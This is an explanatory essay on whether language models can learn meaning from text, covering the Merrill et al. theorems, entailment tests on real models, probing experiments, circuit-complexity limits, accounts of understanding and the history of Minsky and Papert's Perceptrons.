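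The English version makes a problem with emulation easier to see than the Python version does. Anyone who reads "There is a number. Fifty-one is less than it" understands it but can't tell whether it is true, because they don't know which number the writer has in mind. We wouldn't normally call that a failure to understand English. Similarly, a programmer who reads `return n < M` without knowing M understands what the function does and lacks only the value of M. Emulation doesn't distinguish between lacking that value and failing to understand the language, because it requires the learner to know the values of expressions and not just how those values depend on M.

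Merrill and colleagues also note that the value of an expression in their model depends only on the surrounding text, while in natural language the reference of a word like "that" depends on the situation. They think this dependence on the situation would make the learner's task harder or even impossible, but leave the proof to others. They take values to be what *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls linguistic meaning, which stays the same across contexts of use, and not speaker meaning, which is what somebody intends to communicate on a particular occasion. Bender and Koller care about both. The theorem would still hold if the values were speakers' intentions and the oracle could reveal whether two intentions were the same, since the proof doesn't depend on what the values are.

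An appendix adds possible worlds to allow for authors who are unsure about the facts. In the first version, a single author considers several worlds possible. A sentence counts as true if it is true in all of them, and the oracle reports two sentences as the same if they agree in every world. Merrill and colleagues claim that the oracle then identifies exactly which sentences have the same overall value, so both main theorems carry over.

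The proof of this claim contains a mistake. Suppose the author considers two worlds possible, one where it is raining and one where it is dry. "It is raining" and "it is dry" are each true in only one world, so both have the overall value false. But their truth values differ in each world, so the oracle reports that they are different. The proof is easy to repair if the learner knows one sentence that is true in every world, such as "zero equals zero". The learner can then compare any other sentence with that one, and the oracle reports a match exactly when the other sentence is true in every world.

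In the second version, a corpus combines the work of many authors, each with a different view of the world. A sentence counts as true if at least one author believes it, and the oracle reports that two sentences are the same if at least one author gives them the same truth value. Merrill and colleagues show that two sentences reported as "same" can now differ in their overall truth value. For example, if one author rejects both sentences and another accepts only the second, the oracle reports "same" because of the first author, but only the second sentence counts as true. They conclude that even infinitely many assertions would leave the meaning undetermined, and suggest that this version may be a natural model of the corpora used to train language models.

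This conclusion is too strong for a learner that knows a single sentence everyone accepts. If it compares another sentence with "zero equals zero", the oracle reports a match exactly when at least one author believes the other sentence. A learner that knows no true sentence couldn't work this out, because nothing in the oracle's reports distinguishes truth from falsehood. So the appendix returns to the question on which Michael disagrees with Bender and Koller, which is how much a learner must start with before text becomes informative. The proof about LEQ doesn't rely on the appendix, so these problems don't affect it.

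### How later writers cite the theorem

Within a year, Potts returned to the subject with Icard and colleagues in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They say that the theorem identifies limits on learning from text, "albeit under very strong assumptions" about what learning the meaning of a symbol involves. This seems the fairest short description. They also argue that the octopus lacks information that other data could supply, and they see no obvious limit in principle on what it could learn if the messages through the cable included images, sound and sensor readings. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), which Merrill co-wrote, says that nobody knows whether natural language is non-emulatable in the same way.

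Recent papers tend to omit the qualifications. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) mentions the positive result for strongly transparent languages, but it calls the theorem "the formal version" of Bender and Koller's claim that a system cannot learn meaning from form. That claim concerns the missing connection between words and the world, which neither theorem addresses. The positive theorem even shows that a system can learn a lot from form that includes assertions.

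*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves a separate result about pragmatic meaning and names the 2021 theorem as the most similar work. It summarizes that theorem as showing that there are languages for which even a perfect learner with an oracle and unlimited data cannot recover which utterances have the same meaning. This summary is misleading in two ways. No single language in LEQ has this property, because a learner designed for that language can have the value of m built in. "Unlimited" also has to mean any finite amount the learner chooses, because a learner that saw the result for every n could determine whether m is 51, some other number or infinite.

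## Recovering semantic relations from text, in theory and in experiment

The learner in the LEQ theorem must settle on an answer after finitely many comparisons. A perfect language model would provide far more information, since it would give the exact probability of every text. William Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen argue in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that these probabilities can be used to determine which sentences entail which, if the writers of the text chose their sentences in a certain way.

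### Entailment from probabilities

The simplest version of their theorem assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe, with stopping as one more option. Let p(x y) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when p(x y) = p(x x).

The proof starts from the fact that a text can begin with x and y only if its author believes both. So p(x y) is a sum over every state of belief in which both are true, and p(x x) is a sum over every state in which x is true. These speakers are equally likely to say any sentence they believe, so a state that appears in both sums contributes the same amount to each. The sums are therefore equal only if y is true in every state where x is true, which means that x entails y.

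Suppose John has zero, one or two cats, with equal probability, and speakers know the number. They can say "John has at least one cat", say "John has at least two cats", or stop. "At least two" followed by "at least one" has probability 1/27, the same as "at least two" said twice, so "at least two" entails "at least one". "At least one" does not entail "at least two", because "at least one" followed by "at least two" has probability 1/27, while "at least one" said twice has probability 13/108, over three times as much.

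Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice held that they try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen define a "Gricean" speaker, who is more likely to say a sentence the more it tells the listener and the less it costs to say. For such speakers the test becomes

p(x y) / p(x END) = p(y y) / p(y END),

where END marks the end of the text. Saying y a second time tells the listener nothing, so the right-hand side depends only on what y costs. If x entails y, then y is just as uninformative after x, and the left-hand side has the same value.

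In the cat example, each option's weight is the factor by which it multiplies the listener's probability for the true number, halved for spoken sentences to account for the effort of speaking. The listener initially treats the three numbers as equally likely. If John has two cats, "at least two" raises the probability of the truth from 1/3 to 1, so its weight is 3/2. "At least one" has a weight of 3/4, and stopping has a weight of 1. Dividing each weight by the total gives the second row of this table.

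| True number | Said so far | "At least one" | "At least two" | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 3/7 | 0 | 4/7 |
| 2 | Nothing | 3/13 | 6/13 | 4/13 |
| 1 | "At least one" | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 | "At least one" | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 2 | "At least two" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

After "at least two", adding "at least one" is half as likely as stopping. After "at least one", repeating it is also half as likely as stopping, whichever number is true. Both sides of the equation are therefore 1/2, as expected, since "at least two" entails "at least one". When the two phrases are swapped, the left-hand side is about 0.24 and the right-hand side is 1/2, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two".

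However, the equation can also hold without entailment. This can happen when y nearly contradicts x, as stated in an erratum to the original paper, according to *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The cat example suggests that it can also happen in milder cases. Suppose 14% of speakers believe that John has no cats, 21% that he has one and 65% that he has two, while the listener still starts with equal probabilities. "At least one" followed by "at least two" is then exactly half as likely as "at least one" followed by the end, so the test indicates an entailment that doesn't exist. Speakers who believe John has two cats are keen to add the second sentence, but those who believe he has one never add it, and the two effects cancel. For Gricean speakers' sentences, the equation is therefore a necessary condition for entailment but not quite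 a sufficient one.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen also prove more generally that the probabilities of texts determine any relation between the meanings of sentences, as long as any two possible assignments of meanings that disagree about the relation would give some text different probabilities. This assumes almost nothing about speakers except that meaning affects what they say. But the result gives no method for recovering the relation, and there may be no program that does so.

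### How much text the test needs

Nobody has the exact probabilities, and counting sentences in a corpus gives poor estimates of them. Most sentences are rare, and the test compares ratios, so a tiny error in a rare sentence's probability can ruin the result. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, would be enough for sentences of four words. For sentences of ten words, they estimate 10¹⁷, ten million times as many.

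Even these figures look too low. The estimate assumes that each extra word makes a text about 21 times rarer. The test requires the probabilities of pairs of sentences, so the appendix first doubles the length, but the final formula omits this factor of two. Restoring it gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ sentences for four words and about 10³² for ten.

A language model might do better than counting, because it can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen. But the test depends on p(y y), the probability that somebody says the same thing twice in a row, which people rarely do, so a model can get it badly wrong with almost no effect on its training loss. In a simulation with three possible worlds and artificial Gricean speakers, a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two still separated entailed from non-entailed pairs, and did so better than raw counts.

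### The test on real language models

Merrill and colleagues tried the test on twelve models, the smallest and largest of six families, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters to Llama 2 with 70 billion. They turned the equation into a score by taking logarithms:

log p(x y) − log p(x END) − log p(y y) + log p(y END).

Entailed pairs should score about zero. Merrill and colleagues expected the other pairs to score higher, since speakers who avoid redundancy should rarely add a sentence the listener can already infer.

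The experiments used four general datasets of labelled sentence pairs: RTE, with about 2,500 pairs, and MNLI, WaNLI and ANLI, with 100,000 to 393,000 each. They also used five smaller sets, generated from templates to test particular constructions. Performance was measured by ROC-AUC, which here is the chance that the score ranks a random entailed pair and a random non-entailed pair in the right order, so guessing gives 50%.

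On all four general datasets, the score tended to be higher for the entailed pairs, which is the wrong direction. With the direction reversed, the test distinguished the two kinds of pair better than chance and better than a baseline that uses only sentence length, though far from perfectly. Models that were better at predicting ordinary text also did better on this reversed test. Across saved training stages of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, performance on three of the datasets rose sharply at around a billion training tokens.

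On the template sets, the reversed test worked for passives, quantifiers and sentences with an optional recipient ("Liam baked Noah a cake"). The original direction worked better for "and" and "or" and, in most cases, for numbers.

Merrill and colleagues then fitted the weights of the four terms by regression on labelled examples. The fitted weights broadly matched the reversed test, but with less weight on the two terms about y alone. Merrill and colleagues suspect that transformers overestimate p(y y) because they tend to copy earlier text.

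A model could get these results without much understanding of entailment. In the general datasets, an entailed sentence usually shares its topic and many of its words with the first sentence, and any model will give such a continuation a high probability. The length baseline doesn't control for this. The passives are better evidence, because after "Olivia saw Mia" the model has to give "Mia was seen" a higher probability than "Olivia was seen", and both names appear in the first sentence, so word overlap doesn't favor either one.

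The reversal also doesn't by itself refute the assumption that speakers avoid redundancy. The theorem implies that entailed pairs score zero, but not that all other pairs score higher. In the example with equal numbers of speakers, "at least one" followed by "at least two" scores about −0.7, although every speaker is perfectly Gricean. The second sentence is informative when it is true, but it is often false, and speakers who believe there are two cats would usually have said so in the first sentence. This one example cannot explain the results on hundreds of thousands of pairs, but it shows that a reversal can occur even when speakers avoid redundancy.

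### Redundancy in what people write

Merrill and colleagues found more direct evidence against that assumption. They searched books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and online answers for sentences entailed by the five sentences before them. They kept only cases on which two automatic classifiers agreed, then removed mistakes by hand. The share of sentences that remained ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in one of the news collections. They estimate that Gricean speakers would produce such a sentence at most about 0.005% of the time, so people are at least 50 to 400 times as redundant as the theory allows.

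About 44% of the cases were repetitions. In one, a reviewer complains of finding a lemon in his beer and adds "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions, such as when a reviewer describes watery, salty oysters at length and ends by calling them disappointing.

Speakers might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. If that caused the reversal, repeating x several times before y should remove it, because the listener would almost certainly have understood x by then. With five repetitions, the test became more accurate but stayed reversed. Adding blank tokens instead of repetitions gave much of the same improvement, so the gain probably came from the extra computation that padding allows.

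Merrill and colleagues prefer an account based on explanation. A good explanation makes its conclusion easier to take in, so the effort of saying y should depend on what came before. If x greatly reduces that effort, the score for the pair goes up, and this may happen most often when x entails y. The account predicts that irrelevant material in x lowers the score. For example, "Olivia lives in France" should score lower after "Olivia lives in Paris. James lives in Tokyo" than after "Olivia lives in Paris" alone. This prediction held for the models with about 65 billion parameters or more, but not consistently for smaller ones.

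Merrill and colleagues call this weak evidence, and the account doesn't yet explain when the original direction should work better. They also acknowledge that the models might be estimating the probabilities wrongly, in which case the reversal would be evidence about the models, not about human writers.

### Training on a transparent language

Zhaofeng Wu, Merrill and others tested the other positive theorem, which concerns strongly transparent languages, in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They generated formulas of propositional logic, such as ((¬T) ∨ F), where T is true, F is false, ¬ is "not" and ∨ is "or". The training text consisted of 819 million statements that two formulas have the same value. T and F never appeared alone on either side of an equals sign, so no statement gave a formula's value directly.

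Wu and colleagues trained two models of about 87 million parameters each. One predicted the next token, like GPT-2, and the other filled in blanks, like RoBERTa. They then froze the models and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict from the models' vectors for two new formulas whether the formulas had equal values. They also tested the models directly by comparing the probabilities of T and F in a suitable blank.

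To test whether transparency mattered, they repeated everything with a changed language in which (¬T) also turns any T in the neighbouring part of the formula into F, and (¬F) turns any F there into T. The formula ((¬T) ∨ T) is true in ordinary logic but false in the changed language, because the second T counts as F.

| Test | Next-token model, transparent | Next-token model, changed | Blank-filling model, transparent | Blank-filling model, changed |
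|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Probe with attention | 100.0% | 82.5% | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| Direct question | 97.0% | 91.1% | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Probes on untrained networks scored at chance (50%), so the probes weren't solving the task themselves. The 82.5% is an average over five runs of the probe, one of which failed completely.

The transparent result counters a claim by Bender and Koller, who had cited GPT-2's failure to complete "Three plus five equals" as one that any model trained only on form would share. A model trained only on statements of equality can learn to evaluate new expressions. But when the training text contained a = b without a = a and b = b, the simple probe stayed at chance. Adding those statements raised its accuracy to 92.7%, and adding b = a as well raised it to 98.8%. Ordinary text contains few statements of the form a = a,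 such as "Corgis are Corgis".

The comparison between the two languages is harder to interpret. In the changed language, the value of T depends on its surroundings, but a complete formula still has one fixed value, and the models only had to compare complete formulas. The search procedure from the positive theorem would therefore work just as well on them. The changed language also requires an extra step, since the model has to work out which symbols have switched. The drop shows that this language is harder to learn, but the reason may have little to do with the missing information in LEQ.

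Wu and colleagues also looked for a non-transparent phenomenon in English. "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, although both names refer to the same man. But "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are either both true or both false. The team trained probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large to distinguish the two kinds of substitution. The probes were perfect on simple sentences, where spotting a verb such as "wants" is enough. When every sentence contained both a verb like "wants" and a verb like "speaks", accuracy fell to 50.4% and 51.0%.

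A probe can miss information that a model holds in a more complicated form, and the two models date from 2018 and 2019, so this is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Wu and colleagues also found that such models might be able to learn the distinction with further training on labelled meanings.

### Programs in a grid world

A program passes through a series of states as it runs. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer to predict the next token in programs that steer a robot around a grid, then looked for those states inside the transformer. Before each program, the text showed several pairs of grids, each with the grid before and after the program runs.

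For the program "move, turn right, move", the training text shows where the robot starts and ends, but not the grid after the first "move". Jin and Rinard trained a probe to read missing grids like this one from the transformer's vectors, and the probe became more accurate as the transformer trained.

The probe might be computing the grids itself from a record of the commands. To check this, the researchers kept the programs' text but changed what the commands mean, so that "move" might stand for a turn, and computed the resulting grids. If the probe were interpreting the commands, a new probe should learn these altered grids from the same vectors just as easily. The new probe did worse, which suggests that the vectors already reflect what the commands originally meant.

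This experiment is good evidence that next-token training can lead a model to represent more than the surface of a program. But the model sees several input-output pairs for every program, so the experiment isn't a counterexample to Bender and Koller's Java argument. It fits better with their concession about unit tests, and it supports Michael's view that a learner needs little special equipment to use such examples.

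Developers have since included much more information about execution in the training text. Meta trained its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (2025) partly on records of Python programs that list the values of variables as each line runs. This may well produce a better programming assistant, but it makes the model weaker evidence about what a learner can infer from code alone.

### Has the model recovered the automaton?

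Probes require access to a model's vectors, and their results depend on the choice of classifier. Keyon Vafa and colleagues avoided both problems in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) by using the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about finite automata. Two strings are equivalent with respect to a language if, whenever we append the same string to both, either both results belong to the language or neither does. By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the language exactly when its strings fall into finitely many groups of equivalent strings, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group.

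Parity divides strings into two groups. The strings 1 and 111 are in the same group because adding the same bits to both always gives the same parity, while 11 is in the other group.

This gives two tests of a model that generates sequences. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, and a continuation is legal after only one sequence, the model should allow it after that sequence and reject it after the other. Checking only whether each next token is legal isn't enough. Vafa and colleagues point out that in a game like Connect Four with very tall columns, nearly every move is legal until late in the game, so a model that keeps no record of the board would still make almost no illegal moves.

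Vafa and colleagues' main experiment used turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in New York. The automaton behind the data is the street map, and its states record the taxi's location and destination. Transformers trained on shortest routes almost always produced a legal next turn, and a probe could read the current intersection from their vectors about 90% of the time. But when two routes led to the same state, the model treated them alike in only about one case in ten. The map they reconstructed from the model's routes contained streets that don't exist. When they forced the model to take a different turn 1% of the time, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

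A model trained on random walks through the same streets did much better on both tests, which points to a weakness in the argument against the first model. Shortest routes never include a taxi going round the block, so a model trained only on them predicts its data correctly when it gives that continuation a low probability. The test counts this as an error because the map permits the continuation. Still, the failure after detours is a practical problem, and it shows that a model can make legal turns and be probed successfully, yet be unable to recover from a small detour.

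Vafa and other colleagues used a different test in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it further to predict the forces on them. The formulas that best fit its predicted forces differed from Newton's law and varied between samples of solar systems. This is a fair objection to inferring a grasp of mechanics from accurate orbit predictions. But a planet's next position can be predicted closely from its last few, so the original task did little to make the model represent forces.

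## From a proved limit to a claim about understanding

The taxi and planet experiments show what particular models failed to learn. People who cite the theorems usually want a conclusion about every model of some kind, and their argument has this general form:

1. Models of a certain kind cannot compute the function f.
2. Understanding a language requires computing f.
3. So models of that kind cannot understand a language.

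The conclusion follows from the premises, and theorists have proved the first premise for some kinds of model and some functions. For example, if TC0 and NC1 differ, log-precision transformers cannot compose arbitrarily many permutations of five objects in a single pass. But nobody has proved the second premise, and most of the theorists don't assert it. Kolaitis and Sengupta conclude only that a transformer's abilities depend on resources such as depth, width, precision and input length. They describe relating these worst-case results to trained models as a central challenge.

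### Three accounts of understanding

The second premise depends on what understanding is. In their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues separate this question from how we could tell whether a system understands. They describe three accounts of understanding. Pragmatists hold that understanding a language means using it in the right way, for instance by drawing the right inferences. Internalists require the right internal representations. Referentialists require the ability to tell what would make a sentence true, which depends on what its words refer to.

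If understanding is reliable use, then limits on what a model can represent or learn are relevant, because a model that cannot compute some function f will get some answers wrong. People can still dispute whether computing f is one of the uses that matter. Following a story in which three people swap keys twice probably matters, while following 10,000 swaps probably does not. It is hard to agree on a list of such uses. Potts and colleagues observe that when a system beats the estimated human score on a test of understanding, researchers generally decide that the test was flawed.

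They are dissatisfied partly because the right behaviour can have the wrong cause. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that converses like an adult by looking up every reply in a huge prewritten table. Millière and Buckner report in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that philosophers generally agree such a machine would not be intelligent. Pei Wang makes a similar point about language models in his 2025 talk *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*. He accepts that they solve many problems that usually demand human reasoning, but argues that their mechanism is fundamentally different from what the related disciplines call reasoning. The mechanism doesn't matter on the functional view described in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which treats reasoning as just the ability to break a problem down, apply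 logical rules and reach the correct conclusion.

Theorems about representability can also limit a model's internal structure. If TC0 and NC1 differ, then for long enough sequences, no simple probe can always read the arrangement of five shuffled objects from a transformer's vectors after a single pass. Otherwise, the transformer and the probe together would solve the S5 problem in TC0, which is impossible under that assumption. But the theorem doesn't show whether a model represents the arrangement after five swaps, or anything else that understanding might require. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out.

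A limit on size can even support the claim that a model understands. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so no physical model can store a separate reply to each. A model that answers unfamiliar prompts well must therefore use a method that needs less storage than Blockhead's table of replies. It could still rely on a less extreme form of retrieval, since many of the questions people ask closely resemble something in the training text.

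Reference is different, because more computing power does not supply it, and the relevant theorems are about what text determines. In an exact mirror image of our world, including its physical laws, people would use "left" for what we call right, but their books would contain the same words in the same order as ours. No learner, however powerful, could tell from the words alone which direction "left" refers to. But one look at a labelled arrow would show it, so it is unclear how much understanding the learner lacked before. The theorem about LEQ doesn't address this problem, since it concerns whether two expressions have the same value, not what they refer to.

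Potts and colleagues read Bender and Koller's octopus argument as a combination of referentialism and pragmatism. The octopus cannot connect words to the world, and eventually this shows in its behaviour. They think a model that also learned from images and sound might acquire good stand-ins for the things words refer to. The question of how these stand-ins relate to the actual world would remain, but it also arises for people.

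In John Searle's Chinese room argument, published in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. His written replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that the man still doesn't understand Chinese, so running a program can never be enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system understands, although the man doesn't. Because Searle grants the program perfect performance, his argument doesn't depend on missing information or on any limit to computation. A proof that transformers can compute more or less than we thought would therefore not affect it.

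Intention raises a similar difficulty. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that language models cannot lie as Iago lies to Othello, because lying requires an understanding of what counts as true and an intention to deceive. None of the theorems about circuits or automata defines intention, so none of them can show whether a model has any.

### Four unstated steps

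Even people who agree on what understanding is often move too quickly from the theorem to the conclusion. They commonly assume that a model that can't handle inputs of every length will also fail at the lengths people use. The best reason to take the limits seriously at ordinary lengths comes from experiments such as those in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025). Li and Cotterell studied transformers with softmax attention, fixed precision and no position vectors, in which each position reads only earlier ones. They proved that these transformers recognise exactly the languages definable in a temporal logic with one operator, "at some earlier position".

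This logic can express "the first a or b in the string is an a", which means that some a has no a or b before it. It cannot express "the last a or b is an a", because a later symbol can always change the answer back. The transformers that Li and Cotterell trained generalised perfectly to longer strings for languages inside the class and consistently failed to for languages outside it.

The second of those statements is much closer to ordinary understanding than shuffling five objects, since we often need to know which of two things happened last. But the result is about a network without position vectors that must handle inputs of every length in a single pass, so it does not imply that a large model with position information will lose track of who spoke last in a conversation.

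A limit proved for a single pass also may not apply to the whole system. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) mistakenly describes Hahn's result on parity as contradicting the proof that transformers are Turing-complete. Hahn's transformer answers in a single pass, while the Turing-complete one writes intermediate steps and reads them back, so both results can be true.

If a model calls a program to compute parity, the combined system can give the correct answer for inputs of any length that fits in memory. How much credit the model deserves depends on the account of understanding. Someone who judges by behaviour can assess the whole system, as we do when an accountant uses a spreadsheet. Someone who requires internal structure will want to know what the model itself represents, since the program produced the answer. The model still has to recognise that the question is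 about parity and pass the right bits to the program.

A third step is from exactness to competence. Most English speakers stumble over "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit squeaked", although it only repeats a construction they handle easily when it occurs once. Linguists usually say that these speakers know the rule but run out of working memory, following Noam Chomsky's 1960s distinction between competence and performance. This defence would excuse any failure unless it had evidence behind it, and for people the evidence is that they do better with more time or a pencil.

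The same test gives mixed results for language models. GPT-5.2 did far better on long counting problems when it could write out its reasoning, which suggests that it had a suitable procedure but lacked room to carry it out. The models in *The Illusion of Thinking*, by contrast, did not improve much on the Towers of Hanoi when given the solution procedure, which is evidence against the excuse, at least for those models.

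The last step goes from a limit on an architecture to a limit on training on text, but the two are independent. The TC0 limit applies to a transformer in a single pass even if it learns from video or from controlling a robot, and it doesn't apply to every recurrent network trained on the same text. The theorem about LEQ applies to any learner that has only the oracle's answers, whatever its architecture. To conclude that next-token training on text cannot produce understanding, someone would need a limit that holds for any architecture, as the LEQ theorem does, and an argument that ordinary text contains no more information than the theorem allows.

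### People also lose count

Suppose someone listens to the results of coin tosses and mentally tracks whether the number of heads so far is odd or even. She makes a mistake on one toss in a hundred, and each mistake reverses her answer. After 20 tosses she is right about 83% of the time, and after 200 tosses only about 51%, which is hardly better than guessing. She would do even worse tracking five shuffled objects.

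This creates a dilemma for the general argument. If understanding requires exact answers for inputs of every length, nobody understands odd and even numbers. If it requires only what people manage without help, the first premise has to be about short inputs, and the theorems do not rule out a model answering correctly on those.

Some limits apply equally to people and computers. No algorithm can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof from standard axioms. Dean and Naibo (2024) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* that settling open questions will therefore remain difficult for computers for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people. This limit gives no reason to rank people above machines, and it doesn't prevent either from settling a particular question.

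Sceptics reply that people can recognise and repair their mistakes. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* lists new evidence, experiments, logical scrutiny and debate among the human safeguards, and says that language models do not know whether they are right or wrong. This is a better argument than pointing to the errors. If the listener has a recording of her 20 tosses, she can count twice. When the two counts agree, the chance that she is right rises from 83% to about 96%. When they disagree, she knows that at least one count is wrong.

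The check works because her mistakes in the two counts are independent. A model can also solve a problem twice, but agreement means little if it makes the same mistake both times. Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind* (2026) reports that models often repeat a response after a user tells them it is wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning yet* (2024) found that the models of its time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. The taxi model also had trouble recovering from small detours.

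The sceptics have found a real weakness in the models researchers tested. But none of the theorems shows that a model that writes intermediate steps cannot check its work, so their argument now depends on tests of particular models and may not hold for later ones. People also rely on instruments and each other when they run experiments and debate, so we should give models the same kind of help before concluding that they cannot repair their errors.

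In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concedes that many people fail at the Towers of Hanoi with eight discs, which Claude almost never solved in Apple's tests. But he argues that people often fail because they lack memory, which should not be a problem for models with gigabytes of it. This is a good reply here, because the solution takes only 255 moves and a model that writes them down can reread all of them. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers on the Apple study, told Marcus the team's claim was that the models' written reasoning did not look logical or intelligent, not that people have no limits.

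Marcus also says that artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of computers, so human error doesn't excuse a machine's errors. It is sensible to demand that reliability of a product, but understanding doesn't require it. Most people who understand arithmetic are less reliable at it than a pocket calculator.

### What sceptics and others conclude

Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. This is his main objection, and it is a claim about what training finds, which does not depend on the impossibility theorems. The failures on long inputs support it for many models and tasks. He doesn't reject neural networks altogether, and thinks other designs, especially ones that work better with symbols, may eventually succeed. In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be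 deeply flawed*, he says reasoning is still one of the core problems and lists Judea Pearl, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun among the other sceptics.

In *Why Cannot Large Language Models Ever Make True Correct Reasoning?*, Cheng (2025) makes the much stronger claim that the way language models work prevents them from ever reasoning correctly. According to *Beyond Formalism*, a blog post that disagrees with him, Cheng requires an argument's premises to provide conclusive and relevant evidence for its conclusion, and rejects classical logic in favour of strong relevant logics. If this summary is right, his conclusion depends mostly on his definition of correct reasoning. That definition would also exclude much of what mathematicians do, since they normally use classical logic. A model with no built-in guarantee of correctness may still reason correctly on a given occasion, as a person may.

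*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey by Peiyang Song and colleagues, treats some failures as intrinsic to the architecture. It is hard to show that a failure is intrinsic just by observing it. Multiplication seemed to be an intrinsic failure until Deng, Choi and Shieber found a better way to train for it. Song told Live Science that neural networks are clearly part of the path to general intelligence, but that scaling alone probably won't fix every reasoning failure. Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute went further in the same article, saying that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". He described their reasoning as next-token prediction "dressed up as a chain of thought". But a transformer that predicts one token at a time can in principle solve any problem in P if it writes enough steps. The term "next-token prediction" describes only the form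 of the output and leaves open what computation produces each token.

Other researchers leave the question open. Potts and colleagues know of no definitive reason to think that models trained by predicting parts of their data could never understand language, and say that scepticism about future models "may be premature", though they do not claim that such training is enough. Millière and Buckner think that language models already do more than Blockhead, because they can combine patterns from their training data into new outputs. They propose treating mere retrieval as the default explanation and looking for evidence against it. This standard is demanding, but experiments can support either side, whereas Cheng's position makes them irrelevant.

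### What "Perceptrons" proved

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about an early kind of neural network. They defined a perceptron as a combination of many tests, each of which depends on some of the points in an image and returns 1 or 0. The perceptron adds up the weighted results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. They proved that a perceptron can compute the parity of n points only if at least one of its tests depends on all n.

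Suppose there are three points and every test looks at no more than two. Rearranging the points does not change their parity, so if we average the perceptron's total over all rearrangements, the average stays on the correct side of the threshold. This average depends only on k, the number of black points. Since no test looks at more than two points, the average is a polynomial in k of degree at most 2, much as the number of pairs of black points is k(k − 1)/2. For parity, the average must be below the threshold at k = 0, above it at 1, below it at 2 and above it at 3. It must therefore cross the threshold three times, but a polynomial of degree at most 2 can cross it at most twice.

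Minsky and Papert also proved that telling whether a figure is connected requires tests that look at more and more points as the image grows. People also find it hard to tell whether the pattern on the book's cover is connected.

The theorems did not cover networks with further layers of adjustable units. Researchers already knew that such networks could compute any Boolean function, but they had no efficient way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote of their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they said that almost nothing was known about what networks with an extra layer could compute, but that they believed it was little more than simple perceptrons could. According to the lecture notes *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis*, other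 researchers concluded that neural networks in general could not compute the parity of two bits, and that no method for training multilayer networks existed.

Historians disagree about how much the book was responsible for the decline in neural network research. According to the lecture notes, these false conclusions set the field back by more than a decade. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996), he argues that researchers could interpret the proofs in several ways, and that the view that neural networks had failed became official because symbolic AI, which programs computers with explicit rules, was gaining institutions and funding. Minsky and Papert later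 blamed the decline on the lack of better learning methods.

Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. But he points out that more than half of the book is about what perceptrons can do. He writes that they had wanted to find out which tasks suit which machines, while the rest of the field wanted a verdict on neural networks as a whole. He also recognises in the debate the old argument that if you start with only associations, you can never get to general ideas. The general argument about language models has the same form, with next-token prediction in place of associations.

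The closest modern parallel to the limits in *Perceptrons* is the theorem about finding a grandparent, which holds for one attention layer but not for two. The TC0 limit, however, holds for any fixed number of layers, so adding a few more would not remove it. We therefore can't assume that today's limits will disappear as those in *Perceptrons* did.

### Universality does not imply understanding

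The opposite error is to infer understanding from a positive theorem. Transformers that write intermediate steps can simulate any Turing machine. If a human mind is a computation, some Turing machine can simulate it, so some transformer can too. People then conclude that language models can understand, or already do.

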